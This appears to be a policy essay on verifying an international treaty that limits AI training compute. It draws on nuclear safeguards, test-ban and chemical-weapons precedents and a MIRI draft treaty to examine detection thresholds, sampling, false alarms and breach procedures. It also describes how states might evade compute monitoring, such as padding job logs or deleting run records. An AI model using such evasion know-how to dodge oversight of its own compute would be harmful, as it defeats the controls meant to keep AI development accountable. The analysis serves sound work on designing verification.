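A significant quantity of plutonium is the same whether a state takes it in a day or a year. For chips, the quantity depends on how long they run undetected, because a small cluster can do as much training as a large one if it has enough time. The parties could therefore set a significant quantity in FLOP and convert it into chips based on how long a cluster might stay hidden. The table shows this conversion for H100s at 40% utilisation, which is in the middle of the usual range for language models.

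| Time until detection | H100s that reach 10^24 FLOP | H100s that reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4,200 | 420,000 |
| 30 days | 970 | 97,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 80 | 8,000 |

If a treaty's limit is 10^24 FLOP and its inspectors expect to find hidden clusters within a year, they need to worry about any cluster of 80 or more chips. The MIRI draft sets a stricter cut-off of 16 H100s.

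Timely detection is much harder than in the nuclear case. A site with 100,000 H100s passes 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, while the IAEA's shortest timeliness goal is a month. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium may be able to recover it, but a state can copy a trained model to a laptop-sized drive before anyone arrives. At the largest sites, the verifier therefore needs either continuous monitoring or a significant quantity well above the limit.

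Nuclear inspectors can use statistical methods because they have an itemised list of material to compare with what they find. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a similar "Hardware Inventory Report" for data centres, covering chips, memory, networking and cooling. She rates its feasibility as currently low because no international body can demand one. A compute treaty would remove that obstacle, but it would not solve the problem of chips that a state never listed.

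### Effective verification

American officials have usually judged arms control treaties by a looser standard, "effective verification". Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that under this standard the United States must be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker added in 1992 that monitoring should reveal patterns of marginal violations.

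By this standard, a verifier can miss a violation that doesn't matter much. One extra bomb would hardly change the balance between two countries with thousands each, but it would matter enormously in a country that had none.

A secret training run of 10^24 FLOP, using known methods, would probably not be militarily significant, because anyone can already download DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times as much compute to train. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP might be significant. The parties could therefore set the limit at 10^24 FLOP and still call verification effective if inspectors reliably caught runs ten times that size.

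"In time to respond" also needs a number. A rival with 100,000 H100s would need 29 days to match a run of 10^26 FLOP, and longer if the treaty had required it to dismantle or switch off its chips. If the verifier detects the violation only after the cheating state has started using the model, the rival would spend that month at a disadvantage. The harm depends on how large an advantage the model gives, which nobody can measure in advance the way military planners could count missiles.

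Baker's concern about marginal violations applies to developers who split their work into pieces below the threshold. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist develop a way to detect such splitting, based on what cloud providers can realistically observe. Their conclusion that detection is likely feasible doesn't necessarily apply to states, because a government that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report it.

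### One per cent of a large site

Consider a declared site with 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of 990 trillion operations per second, working at 40% utilisation for 30 days:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP

If monitoring accounts for 99% of this, about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP a month is unaccounted for, which is enough to break a 10^24 FLOP limit every month. Accumulating 10^26 FLOP at that rate would take about eight years. An error of 1% is therefore unacceptable if the parties care about runs of 10^24 FLOP, but easily acceptable if they care only about runs of 10^26 FLOP.

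The calculation assumes that the hidden work runs as efficiently as the declared work, that the developer can combine it into one run, and that the state knows how much it can hide. The eight-year figure also assumes that algorithms do not improve. If they improve 2.8-fold a year, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, and the developer adopts each improvement immediately, the hidden 1% would take a little over two years to match a 10^26 FLOP run using today's algorithms.

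A state could also misuse one per cent of a month's computing by diverting 1,000 of its 100,000 chips all month, or all of them for seven hours. The IAEA makes a similar distinction between "protracted diversion", in which a state removes material a little at a time, and "abrupt diversion". A monthly total might miss both. A live power meter has a good chance of detecting the seven-hour misuse, because the whole site's power use would change at once, but it may not detect the misuse of 1,000 chips among 100,000.

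Nuclear accounting has the same trouble with large plants. According to Cochran, the typical discrepancy at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel is 0.5% to 1% of the material passing through. A state could hide the diversion of one significant quantity over about a year at a pilot plant, or about a month at a large commercial plant. Better instruments only partly solve this. According to Nuclear Engineering International, field instruments measure nuclear material with an uncertainty of 1% to 10%, and laboratory analysis of samples reduces it to between 0.1% and 1%.

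The laboratory methods are meant to catch "bias defects", tiny shortfalls spread over many items. In a data centre, a state could create one by logging every honest job as 1% longer than it was. No chip would be missing and no single entry would look wrong. The verifier would have to re-run enough jobs, and time them precisely enough, to detect that the logs consistently overstated how long jobs took.

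### How many chips to check

Inspectors can catch a state that misuses 1,000 of 100,000 chips by checking a small random sample. If each check has a 1% chance of landing on a misused chip, the chance that n checks all miss is 0.99^n. After 230 checks this falls just below 10%, so the inspectors have a 90% chance of sampling at least one misused chip. For the IAEA's "low" detection probability of 20%, they need only 23 checks.

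Several assumptions make this look easier than it is:

- The inspectors choose the chips at random, and the operator can't predict the choice.
- The operator can't stop the forbidden work or move it when inspectors approach.
- A check always recognises misuse. If it does so only half the time, the inspectors need 460 checks.
- The chips are misused the whole time. If they do forbidden work for only a tenth of each day, the number rises to about 2,300.

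Timing matters even more when a state misuses the whole site at once. Checks spread randomly over the month still give a 90% chance that at least one falls within the seven hours. But if inspectors do all 230 checks during a one-day visit, the visit has only about a 4% chance of overlapping with the violation.

Inspectors also need to check more chips at larger sites to detect the same number of misused chips. If a site has 10,000 chips and 1,000 are misused, the misused chips are 10% of the total and 22 checks are enough. If the site has a million chips, the same 1,000 are only 0.1% of the total and inspectors need about 2,300 checks. A rule that required inspectors to check a fixed number of chips per site would therefore be weakest at the largest sites.

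A modest detection probability can still deter a long violation. If each month's inspection has a 20% chance of discovering hidden work, a state that cheats for a year has a 93% chance of getting caught. The deterrent is much weaker against a state that needs only one month, because its chance of getting caught is only 20%.

### Most alarms may be false

Suppose one declared site in 1,000 violates the agreement. The technical body tests every site once, and the test flags 90% of the sites in violation and 5% of the compliant ones. Out of 100,000 sites, it flags 90 of the 100 in violation and 4,995 of the 99,900 that are compliant. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged sites, or about 1.8%, are actually in violation.

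No country has close to 100,000 large data centres, but the proportion of alarms that are real is the same for any number. It depends on how rare cheating is, which is itself an assumption. An official who believes that one site in ten is cheating would calculate from the same test that 67% of alarms are real. Two governments can therefore agree on the test's accuracy and its result but disagree about whether the result shows cheating.

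A second test helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. If both tests have the same error rates and are fully independent, the figures are as follows.

| Alarms at the same site | Chance that the site is cheating | Share of cheating sites that trigger them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 90% |
| 2 | 24% | 81% |
| 3 | 85% | 73% |

If a weather simulation draws power in a rhythm that resembles training, a power meter will raise a false alarm each time, so repeating the test would not reveal the error. The verifier should follow such an alarm with a different kind of check, such as re-running the declared job.

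Continuous monitoring requires a low false alarm rate. A meter that checked for violations every five minutes, with a 5% false alarm rate per check, would wrongly flag each honest site about 14 times a day. Operators would soon treat alarms as routine, which would help a cheating state.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing a verification system beforehand to find out which false alarms are typical and what causes them. Both sides would also agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more information, to determine whether an alarm came from technical error or malice. The essay cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. Agreeing on the steps in advance is sensible, but some investigations will end without a clear answer, for instance because a fire destroyed the logs. The parties then have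 to decide which of them the remaining doubt should count against.

### The 6% bound for company audits

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) claim that auditors could limit the error in AI companies' reports of their compute use to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. Their proposal, dated 17 November 2026, develops the audited disclosures that Lifland had recommended a week earlier.

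Each company would log the hours its chips spend on every job, and details such as who started it and what data it used. Software and human reviewers would then separate work that makes AI more capable from everything else. The company would convert the hours from different chips into a common unit, estimate how much capacity stood idle, and publish each category's share of computing, perhaps every two weeks.

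Dean and Larsen think this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. Their 6% is an estimate of what a system could achieve with additional auditing measures and an auditor who has access to detailed internal records, not an error rate from real audits. Classifying the work is part of the difficulty, since they admit that "capabilities" work is hard to define crisply and has many borderline cases.

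The 6% bound would be good enough for their purpose. In their example, research on capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it. If the 6% means six percentage points of the total, the true share behind an audited figure of 20% could be from 14% to 26%, still far below 66%. The same error matters much more for a limit on single training runs. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 6% of the compute is more than 6 × 10^24 FLOP a month, which is six times a 10^24 limit and would add up to 10^26 in about 16 months.

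Their proposal also relies on a law that can punish companies. Dean and Larsen want the reports to go through a channel that penalises false statements, such as financial disclosures, but they still worry about dishonest executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. A state that cheats on a treaty controls its own prosecutors. It can order engineers to lie, refuse the auditor a visa and use its intelligence service to prepare the records. Lifland notes that auditors also have to rule out hidden compute. A company buys most of its chips from suppliers whose invoices an auditor can check, but a state may have its own chip factories. The 6% is therefore closer to a best case for a treaty than to an estimate.

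Random sampling would transfer well. Each disclosure would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects outside capabilities research, weighted by compute. If 1% of that compute went to disguised capabilities work, and reviewers always recognised it, a single disclosure would have a 26% chance of exposing it. A year of fortnightly disclosures would almost certainly expose it.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

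In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union argued about whether imprecise measurements showed that a numerical limit had been broken. The limit came from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in July 1974 and which banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said in 1976 that they would observe the limit.

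Weapon designers can't predict the power, or yield, of an explosion exactly. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could still ask for consultations about them.

The understanding dealt with the tester's uncertainty about its own bombs, but the later dispute came from the verifier's uncertainty. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, and their estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so a 150-kiloton test might look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous.

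Many seismologists thought the accusation was wrong because the American and Soviet test sites had different geology. Analysts had based their formula largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep under the site absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that transmits the waves better. A bomb of the same size therefore produced a stronger signal there, and the formula overstated its yield. In 1986 the CIA reportedly changed its method and lowered its estimates by about 20%. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

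The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site itself. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States exploded a bomb in Nevada in August and the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk in September, while scientists from the other country measured each explosion on site. The Americans placed a cable in a hole near the explosive and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it. Both sides also recorded the seismic waves so they could calibrate their formulas against explosions of known yield. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurement and inspection of larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so American scientists never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

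A verifier of compute could easily repeat the Nevada mistake. Most public research on power use and utilisation concerns Nvidia chips. If analysts applied a formula based on those chips to Chinese chips that did fewer operations per watt, they would overstate every Chinese run, and collecting more readings wouldn't correct the error. The remedy is a joint experiment before the treaty takes effect. Each country could train an agreed model on its own chips while the other measured the run with its own instruments. Both sides could calculate the true number of operations from the code, which nobody can do for a bomb's yield. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s seven hours.

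The allowance for slight breaches applies less well to AI training. A developer can count operations during a run and stop before the limit, so it has less excuse than a bomb designer for exceeding the limit by accident. The verifier's random error is the better reason for a tolerance. The table assumes an honest state that tests or trains exactly at the limit, estimates that are equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor, and a 5% false alarm rate.

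| 95% of estimates fall within a factor of | Raise an alarm above | 90% detection of violations above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 270 kilotons, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 420 kilotons, or 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1.5 | 210 kilotons, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 270 kilotons, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1.3 | 190 kilotons, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 220 kilotons, or 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

If estimates are accurate only to within a factor of 1.5, a verifier can't reliably tell a lawful run from one 80% over the limit. A tolerance clause that didn't allow for this error would produce false accusations. A state that carried out ten honest runs at the limit would have a 40% chance of facing at least one. The pattern across many runs is more reliable than a single estimate, as it was for Soviet nuclear tests, but only if the verifier has first removed any bias from its estimates.

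None of this would hide a run of 10^26 FLOP from a verifier who could measure it at all. The test ban was broadly similar, since a Soviet test of several megatons would have been obvious in any geology. The years of accusations were about tests near the limit, which had the least military importance.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections to allow. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. As Daley recounts in War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than the science. Inspections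 also gave the other side a chance to spy.

Suppose seismographs recorded 50 unexplained events in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would give a 6% chance of reaching the right place, and seven would give 14%. If five of the events were secret tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be 28% and 55%. Even seven visits would not have given confidence unless intelligence helped inspectors choose where to go.

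The same arithmetic applies to challenge inspections of suspected data centres. A country may have hundreds of buildings with unexplained cooling equipment or power lines, and it will want to limit how many foreign inspectors can enter. A quota of seven visits is nearly useless if inspectors choose buildings at random, but it may be enough if an informant has given them an address. Negotiating the quota without discussing intelligence therefore leaves out the more important factor.

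More monitoring doesn't always resolve such disputes. Daley warns in War on the Rocks that records which reveal little today may reveal much more to future AI systems. Each reduction in doubt therefore puts more of the inspected state's secrets at risk, and domestic opponents of a treaty can always cite the remaining doubt to demand more monitoring.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections a full ban on nuclear tests should allow. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easier, but left out underground tests. A compute treaty could fail similarly by limiting training in commercial data centres but leaving out military ones.

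## Who decides that a party is in breach

Suppose inspectors visit a declared data centre and count 600 more H100s than the state has registered, and guards then keep them out of one hall for six hours. The inspectors can report both facts with confidence. But they can't tell from the count whether an official omitted the chips deliberately, or whether an accurate register is essential to the agreement's purpose. Those are legal and political judgments, and the outcome may depend on who makes them. Each state can judge for itself, a council of states can vote, or a court or panel of experts can rule.

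Inspectors have to make some legal judgments, because they apply the counting rules. In the distillation example, they would report either 5 × 10^23 or 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on whether the teacher model's share counts. The technical body could report each kind of computation separately, so that whoever decides the case can see which rule makes the run a violation.

### Each state judges for itself

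General treaty law leaves the first decision to the accusing state. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that state normally gives the other parties three months' written notice before it suspends or terminates a treaty over a breach. If none of them objects, it can go ahead by sending them a formal instrument. If one does, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement.

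An accused state will almost certainly object. If the parties haven't settled within 12 months of the objection, Article 66 of the Vienna Convention lets any of them request conciliation. Each side has 60 days to appoint two conciliators, and the four conciliators have another 60 days to choose a chair. The commission then has a year to report, so its nonbinding report might arrive 28 months after the objection. Only disputes about peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, can go to the International Court of Justice under this article.

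The conciliation procedure in Article 66 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties probably wouldn't bind the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. The United States never ratified the Convention, and China rejected Article 66 when it joined. In the Danube dam case, the International Court of Justice thought that Articles 65 to 67 generally reflected customary law, at least in requiring states to act in good faith. The United States and China would therefore owe each other notice and a serious attempt to settle, but not conciliation.

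The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile shows what can happen when parties judge breaches for themselves and the evidence is secret. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one, without naming the missile. Russia denied it, complained that it had seen no proof, and made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In late 2017 an American official publicly named the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly 500 kilometres.

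The American case relied on two sets of tests. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had first flown the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then flown the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The United States did not publish its tracking data, presumably because doing so would have revealed how it watched Russian tests.

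In December 2018 NATO endorsed the American accusation that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty. The United States gave Russia 60 days to comply, less than the three months in Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its Special Verification Commission was only a place for the parties to talk. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launcher and canister to foreign officials and gave its range as 480 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. American officials stayed away because a display can't show how far a missile flies. The United States then suspended its obligations, and its withdrawal ended the treaty that August. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile over more than 500 kilometres.

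The accusation may well have been true, since American allies who saw intelligence accepted it. But outsiders could not check it, and nobody had the authority to rule on it. A compute treaty would face the same problem if the evidence came from an engineer in a secret data centre, because publishing it could identify the engineer. When governments judge breaches for themselves, they can act on evidence they can't reveal, but others can't easily tell an honest accusation from a pretext.

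### A council votes: the IAEA

The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors has the longest record of judging compliance by vote. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy any non-compliance that it "finds to have occurred", and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state fails to correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance. The agency's members can also vote, by a two-thirds majority, to suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

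According to *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016), the IAEA's members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. When the United States pressed the agency to use the word about Iran in 2003, the agency's lawyers advised that the Director General could decide whether and when to report non-compliance, and what to call it. He chose "breaches" of Iran's obligation to comply. The lawyers thought this meant the same thing, but the wording let governments negotiating with Iran put off a formal finding.

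Iran later argued that the inspectors had never concluded that it was in non-compliance, since they had not used that word. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, rejects this argument in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. The report on Libya's secret weapons programme didn't use the word either, and the IAEA Board still found Libya in non-compliance. A compute treaty could avoid this dispute by specifying which form of report starts the procedure.

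Article XII.C also sets no deadline for reporting to the Security Council. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* stresses that reporting is mandatory, because the Statute uses "shall". But as Goldschmidt points out, the Board can find a state in non-compliance and delay the report.

#### When inspectors can't verify

The IAEA can also act without proof that a state took nuclear material for weapons. Under paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the Board only has to find that the agency can't verify that no material was diverted. The Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. It then "may" report the matter to the Security Council, which gives it more discretion than the "shall" in Article XII.C.

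This rule would suit a compute treaty because a state that erases its logs can make it impossible to prove an illegal training run. The council would only have to find that inspectors couldn't account for enough computation to rule one out. But the rule doesn't cover who is at fault for the gap. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has not admitted inspectors to those sites, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Iran is responsible for refusing access, but the bombing also destroyed part of what the inspectors had been tracking. Fault would be similarly hard to assign if a data centre were damaged in a war.

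#### South Korea and Iran

| Case | Main ground | Board's decision | Votes for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, November 2004 | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | No finding | No vote |
| Iran, September 2005 | Years of undeclared and concealed nuclear work | Non-compliance | 22, 1, 12 |
| Iran, February 2006 | The same | Report to Security Council | 27, 3, 5 |
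| Iran, June 2025 | Failure to explain undeclared material at several sites | Non-compliance | 19, 3, 11 |
| Iran, September 2026 | Continuing non-compliance | Report to Security Council | 23, 3, 8 |

In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had carried out undeclared experiments. In one, they had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Director General called the failure to report this work a matter of "serious concern". The Board repeated the phrase in its chair's summary but adopted no resolution and didn't report the case to the Security Council.

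Goldschmidt lists several reasons for this leniency. South Korea had come forward itself, the amounts were small, and the government cooperated and denied authorising the work. A referral would also have been embarrassing, because the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance for much worse violations and South Korea was taking part in talks over North Korea's nuclear programme. Goldschmidt thinks South Korea was clearly in non-compliance, because its undeclared work had gone on for a long time and some of its early actions looked like attempts to hide it.

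Iran's case was more serious, but the timing of the Board's finding was also political. The Director General had reported the breaches in November 2003. The Board delayed a finding because Iran had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. In August 2005 Iran restarted uranium conversion, which broke its promise to the Europeans but didn't itself breach its safeguards agreement. The next month the Board found Iran in non-compliance, based on the breaches reported almost two years earlier.

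Goldschmidt argues that this inconsistency sets dangerous precedents. The Board also did not find Egypt in non-compliance in 2005, although Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments, some of which continued until 2003. Goldschmidt accepts that Iran's case was very different, because there was no sign of military involvement or a policy of concealment in South Korea or Egypt. But he thinks the Board should have found all three in non-compliance and responded to each according to its gravity. The Board reported Libya in 2004 "for information purposes only" and praised its cooperation.

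Findlay is more sympathetic to the Board because he thinks it needs flexibility to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate cheating. However, the Libyan example suggests the Board could keep this flexibility and still apply the same definition to everyone. Even the number of cases is unclear. Findlay counts eight, including South Korea and Egypt, while VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, counts six, presumably because it leaves out those two.

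A compute treaty could follow Goldschmidt's approach only if a finding of breach did not by itself release the other parties from their obligations. Otherwise, members would have a strong reason to deny that a friendly state's small overrun was a breach. The treaty should require the council to decide separately whether a breach occurred and whether it was material.

#### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The June 2025 finding relied on the rule about inability to verify. Inspectors had found uranium traces at several undeclared places in Iran, and the Board decided that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully in explaining them. As a result, the agency couldn't verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Only 19 of the Board's 35 members voted for the resolution, but it passed because the Board ignores abstentions when it counts a majority.

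Israel attacked Iran the next day (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Members of a future council will know how quickly the attack followed the Board's finding, and this may make them more reluctant to vote to find a party in breach. The resolution didn't authorise an attack, though, and the timing doesn't prove that it caused one.

In November 2025 the Board adopted another resolution but again put off its report to the Security Council. Kitsell (2025), the British ambassador, introduced the resolution on behalf of four Western governments in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*. The Board did not vote to report the non-compliance until 9 September 2026, 15 months after finding it. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Iran rejected the resolution's legal basis, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports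 Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Director General said the agency had by then been without "continuity of knowledge" for more than a year, meaning that inspectors could no longer trace the material from one check to the next. He was quoted by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran.

### Courts and expert panels

A court is much less likely to treat friends and enemies differently, but it is slow and needs the parties' consent. What is now North Macedonia took its Interim Accord dispute with Greece to the International Court of Justice in November 2008 and got a judgment in December 2011. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so both would have to accept its jurisdiction in the compute treaty. The accuser would also have to show its evidence to judges and, normally, to the accused. A government with a source inside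 a secret data centre may find this a worse obstacle than the delay.

The Court can order temporary measures much faster. In 2022 it took less than three weeks to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia ignored the order. A similar order to pause a training run would help only if the state obeyed or someone else could switch off the chips.

The parties to an agreement can let experts determine who is responsible for a violation and still decide the consequences themselves. In 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the staff of its organisation, the OPCW, identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The investigators concluded in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out attacks in March 2017, and the parties later voted to suspend Syria's voting rights over those attacks.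 The case remained political despite the use of experts, because Russia disputed the investigators' authority throughout.

Experts would probably be better at answering a narrow question, such as whether the chips at a certain site performed more than 10^24 FLOP of training under the agreed counting rules, than at deciding whether an overrun defeats the treaty's purpose. Governments may not let them decide the latter. Finke warns that if a council of experts decided when to relax compute limits, states could disagree with its view of the risks and see the council as a threat to their sovereignty. A panel that could declare a great power in material breach would surely provoke the same reaction.

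### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. Inspectors must get inside the site within 108 hours of arriving in the country. The accused state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment.

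No party is publicly known to have requested such an inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997, although the OPCW regularly rehearses for one and has carried out thousands of routine inspections. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention without requesting this kind of inspection. Naming the right building might reveal the accuser's source, and the accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The accused could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser.

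This record suggests that governments will rarely use even a very strong right of inspection, so a compute treaty shouldn't rely on it as the main way to find hidden sites. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations.

Evidence could disappear faster before a compute inspection than before a chemical one, because a state can delete the records of a training run in minutes, while chemicals may leave traces for years. But compute inspectors would have an advantage in looking for the hardware, because 1,000 H100s fill about 125 heavy servers, which are hard to remove unnoticed, and possessing them at an undeclared site is already a violation.

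### The MIRI draft's procedure

Scher and colleagues took much of their procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and made some of it faster. Under Article XI of their draft, a party that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, rather than the ten allowed by the chemical convention. If the explanation doesn't resolve the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council to help settle it. The draft also lets parties request a challenge inspection directly, and doesn't clearly require them to wait for the explanation.

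Once the Council approves an inspection, the accused state must give access within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the officials arrive in time, this should stop anyone from taking away racks of chips or a copy of the model, but people inside could still wipe the disks or send the model out over the internet.

The draft allows at most 20 inspections a year in each party's territory. That is plenty for a small country like Luxembourg but may be too few for China or the United States. If a country had 300 suspicious buildings, inspectors who chose 20 at random would have a 7% chance of visiting any particular one. The accused state must also approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, but the draft has no rule for a state that rejects everyone listed.

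#### The problem of two judges

The draft departs most seriously from its model by requiring the Council to approve each inspection by consensus. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, so either can block an inspection of its own territory. The Council also needs consensus for its other decisions to act, which apparently include finding a violation. It therefore could not find either country in breach without that country's agreement, though the two could act together against anyone else.

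If a two-member Council excluded the accused from the vote, the accuser would be left to judge its own case alone. The Council needs at least one other member to provide an independent judgment. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, a larger Council approves inspections by majority vote, so neither country could veto one.

Scher and colleagues partly compensate for the veto with independent verification. The United States and China each run their own verification effort, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both, unfiltered. Inspectors from both countries must also approve monitored training runs on site. Each country could therefore still learn a good deal about the other's declared sites even if a challenge inspection were vetoed.

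Independent verification helps much less at a hidden site. Satellites may reveal an unusual cooling plant, but somebody has to enter the building to see what it cools. If China blocked the inspection, the United States would know that China had something to hide, though it might be an ordinary military secret. The United States could treat the veto as evidence of a breach, but it couldn't force an inspection. Countries outside the Council would be worse off, since the draft doesn't promise them the same information.

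Without the veto, either country might refuse to join, and an agreement that doesn't allow inspections against their will could still be better than none. The veto also stops parties from using inspections to spy on military sites. A compromise would be to let either country block an inspection only if it switched off the electricity to the suspected site until the two countries had agreed on access. This would protect its secrets, but it couldn't run the site while it blocked the inspection.

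#### Protective Actions

Even if the Council can't agree, Article XII lets a single party take "necessary and proportionate" Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the listed articles. These actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. The party should normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first, and it must publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can respond to an unjustified one as it would to any other violation.

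But the acting country may have a seat on the Council. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre by mistake, a finding that the attack was unnecessary would need American consent. Under the draft, other parties are also asked not to retaliate against Protective Actions that meet its requirements, and China would deny that this one did. In a dispute between the two leading powers, the draft therefore lets one government make the most dangerous decision, whether to attack, on evidence the other may never see.

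Scher and colleagues seem to accept this. They hope that their short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. A treaty can still influence how other countries react, because they are more likely to support the accuser if a neutral panel has confirmed the facts. A government that expects to need their support therefore has a reason to wait for the panel's ruling.

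### Procedures and the speed of a training run

The table shows how much computation a site could perform during each procedure at 50% utilisation.

| Procedure | Duration | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, access after approval | 24 hours | 4.3 × 10^22 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| MIRI draft, explanation | 5 days | 2.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, explanation | 10 days | 4.3 × 10^23 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
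| Article 65, notice | 3 months | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| IAEA, finding to report, Iran 2005–06 | 4 months | 5.7 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| IAEA, finding to report, Iran 2025–26 | 15 months | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Article 66, objection to conciliators' report | 28 months | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

The MIRI deadlines are short enough for a hidden site with 1,000 chips, if somebody discovers it early. Inspectors could be inside within a week, when the site would have reached less than a third of the 10^24 FLOP limit. The deadlines are far too long for a site with 100,000 chips, which would pass that limit within six hours, before the state had to acknowledge the inquiry. The chemical convention's ten days might also be short enough for the smaller site, but the procedures that take months couldn't stop a run at either site.

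IAEA inspections are slower. Krawec writes that the agency draws conclusions about each state roughly once a year. The hardest cases take far longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), Iran and the IAEA agreed on a plan to clear up outstanding questions in August 2007, and the agency issued its final assessment in December 2015. The delay mattered less than it would for AI, because enrichment plants take years to build and inspectors can watch the construction.

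Slow procedures are still suitable for deciding whether a breach releases the other parties from the treaty. That decision is hard to reverse, and taking a few more months may prevent a serious mistake. Stopping a suspicious training run is easier to reverse, because the chips can resume work the next day if the suspicion proves wrong. A treaty could therefore let inspectors stop a run immediately and leave the legal questions for later.

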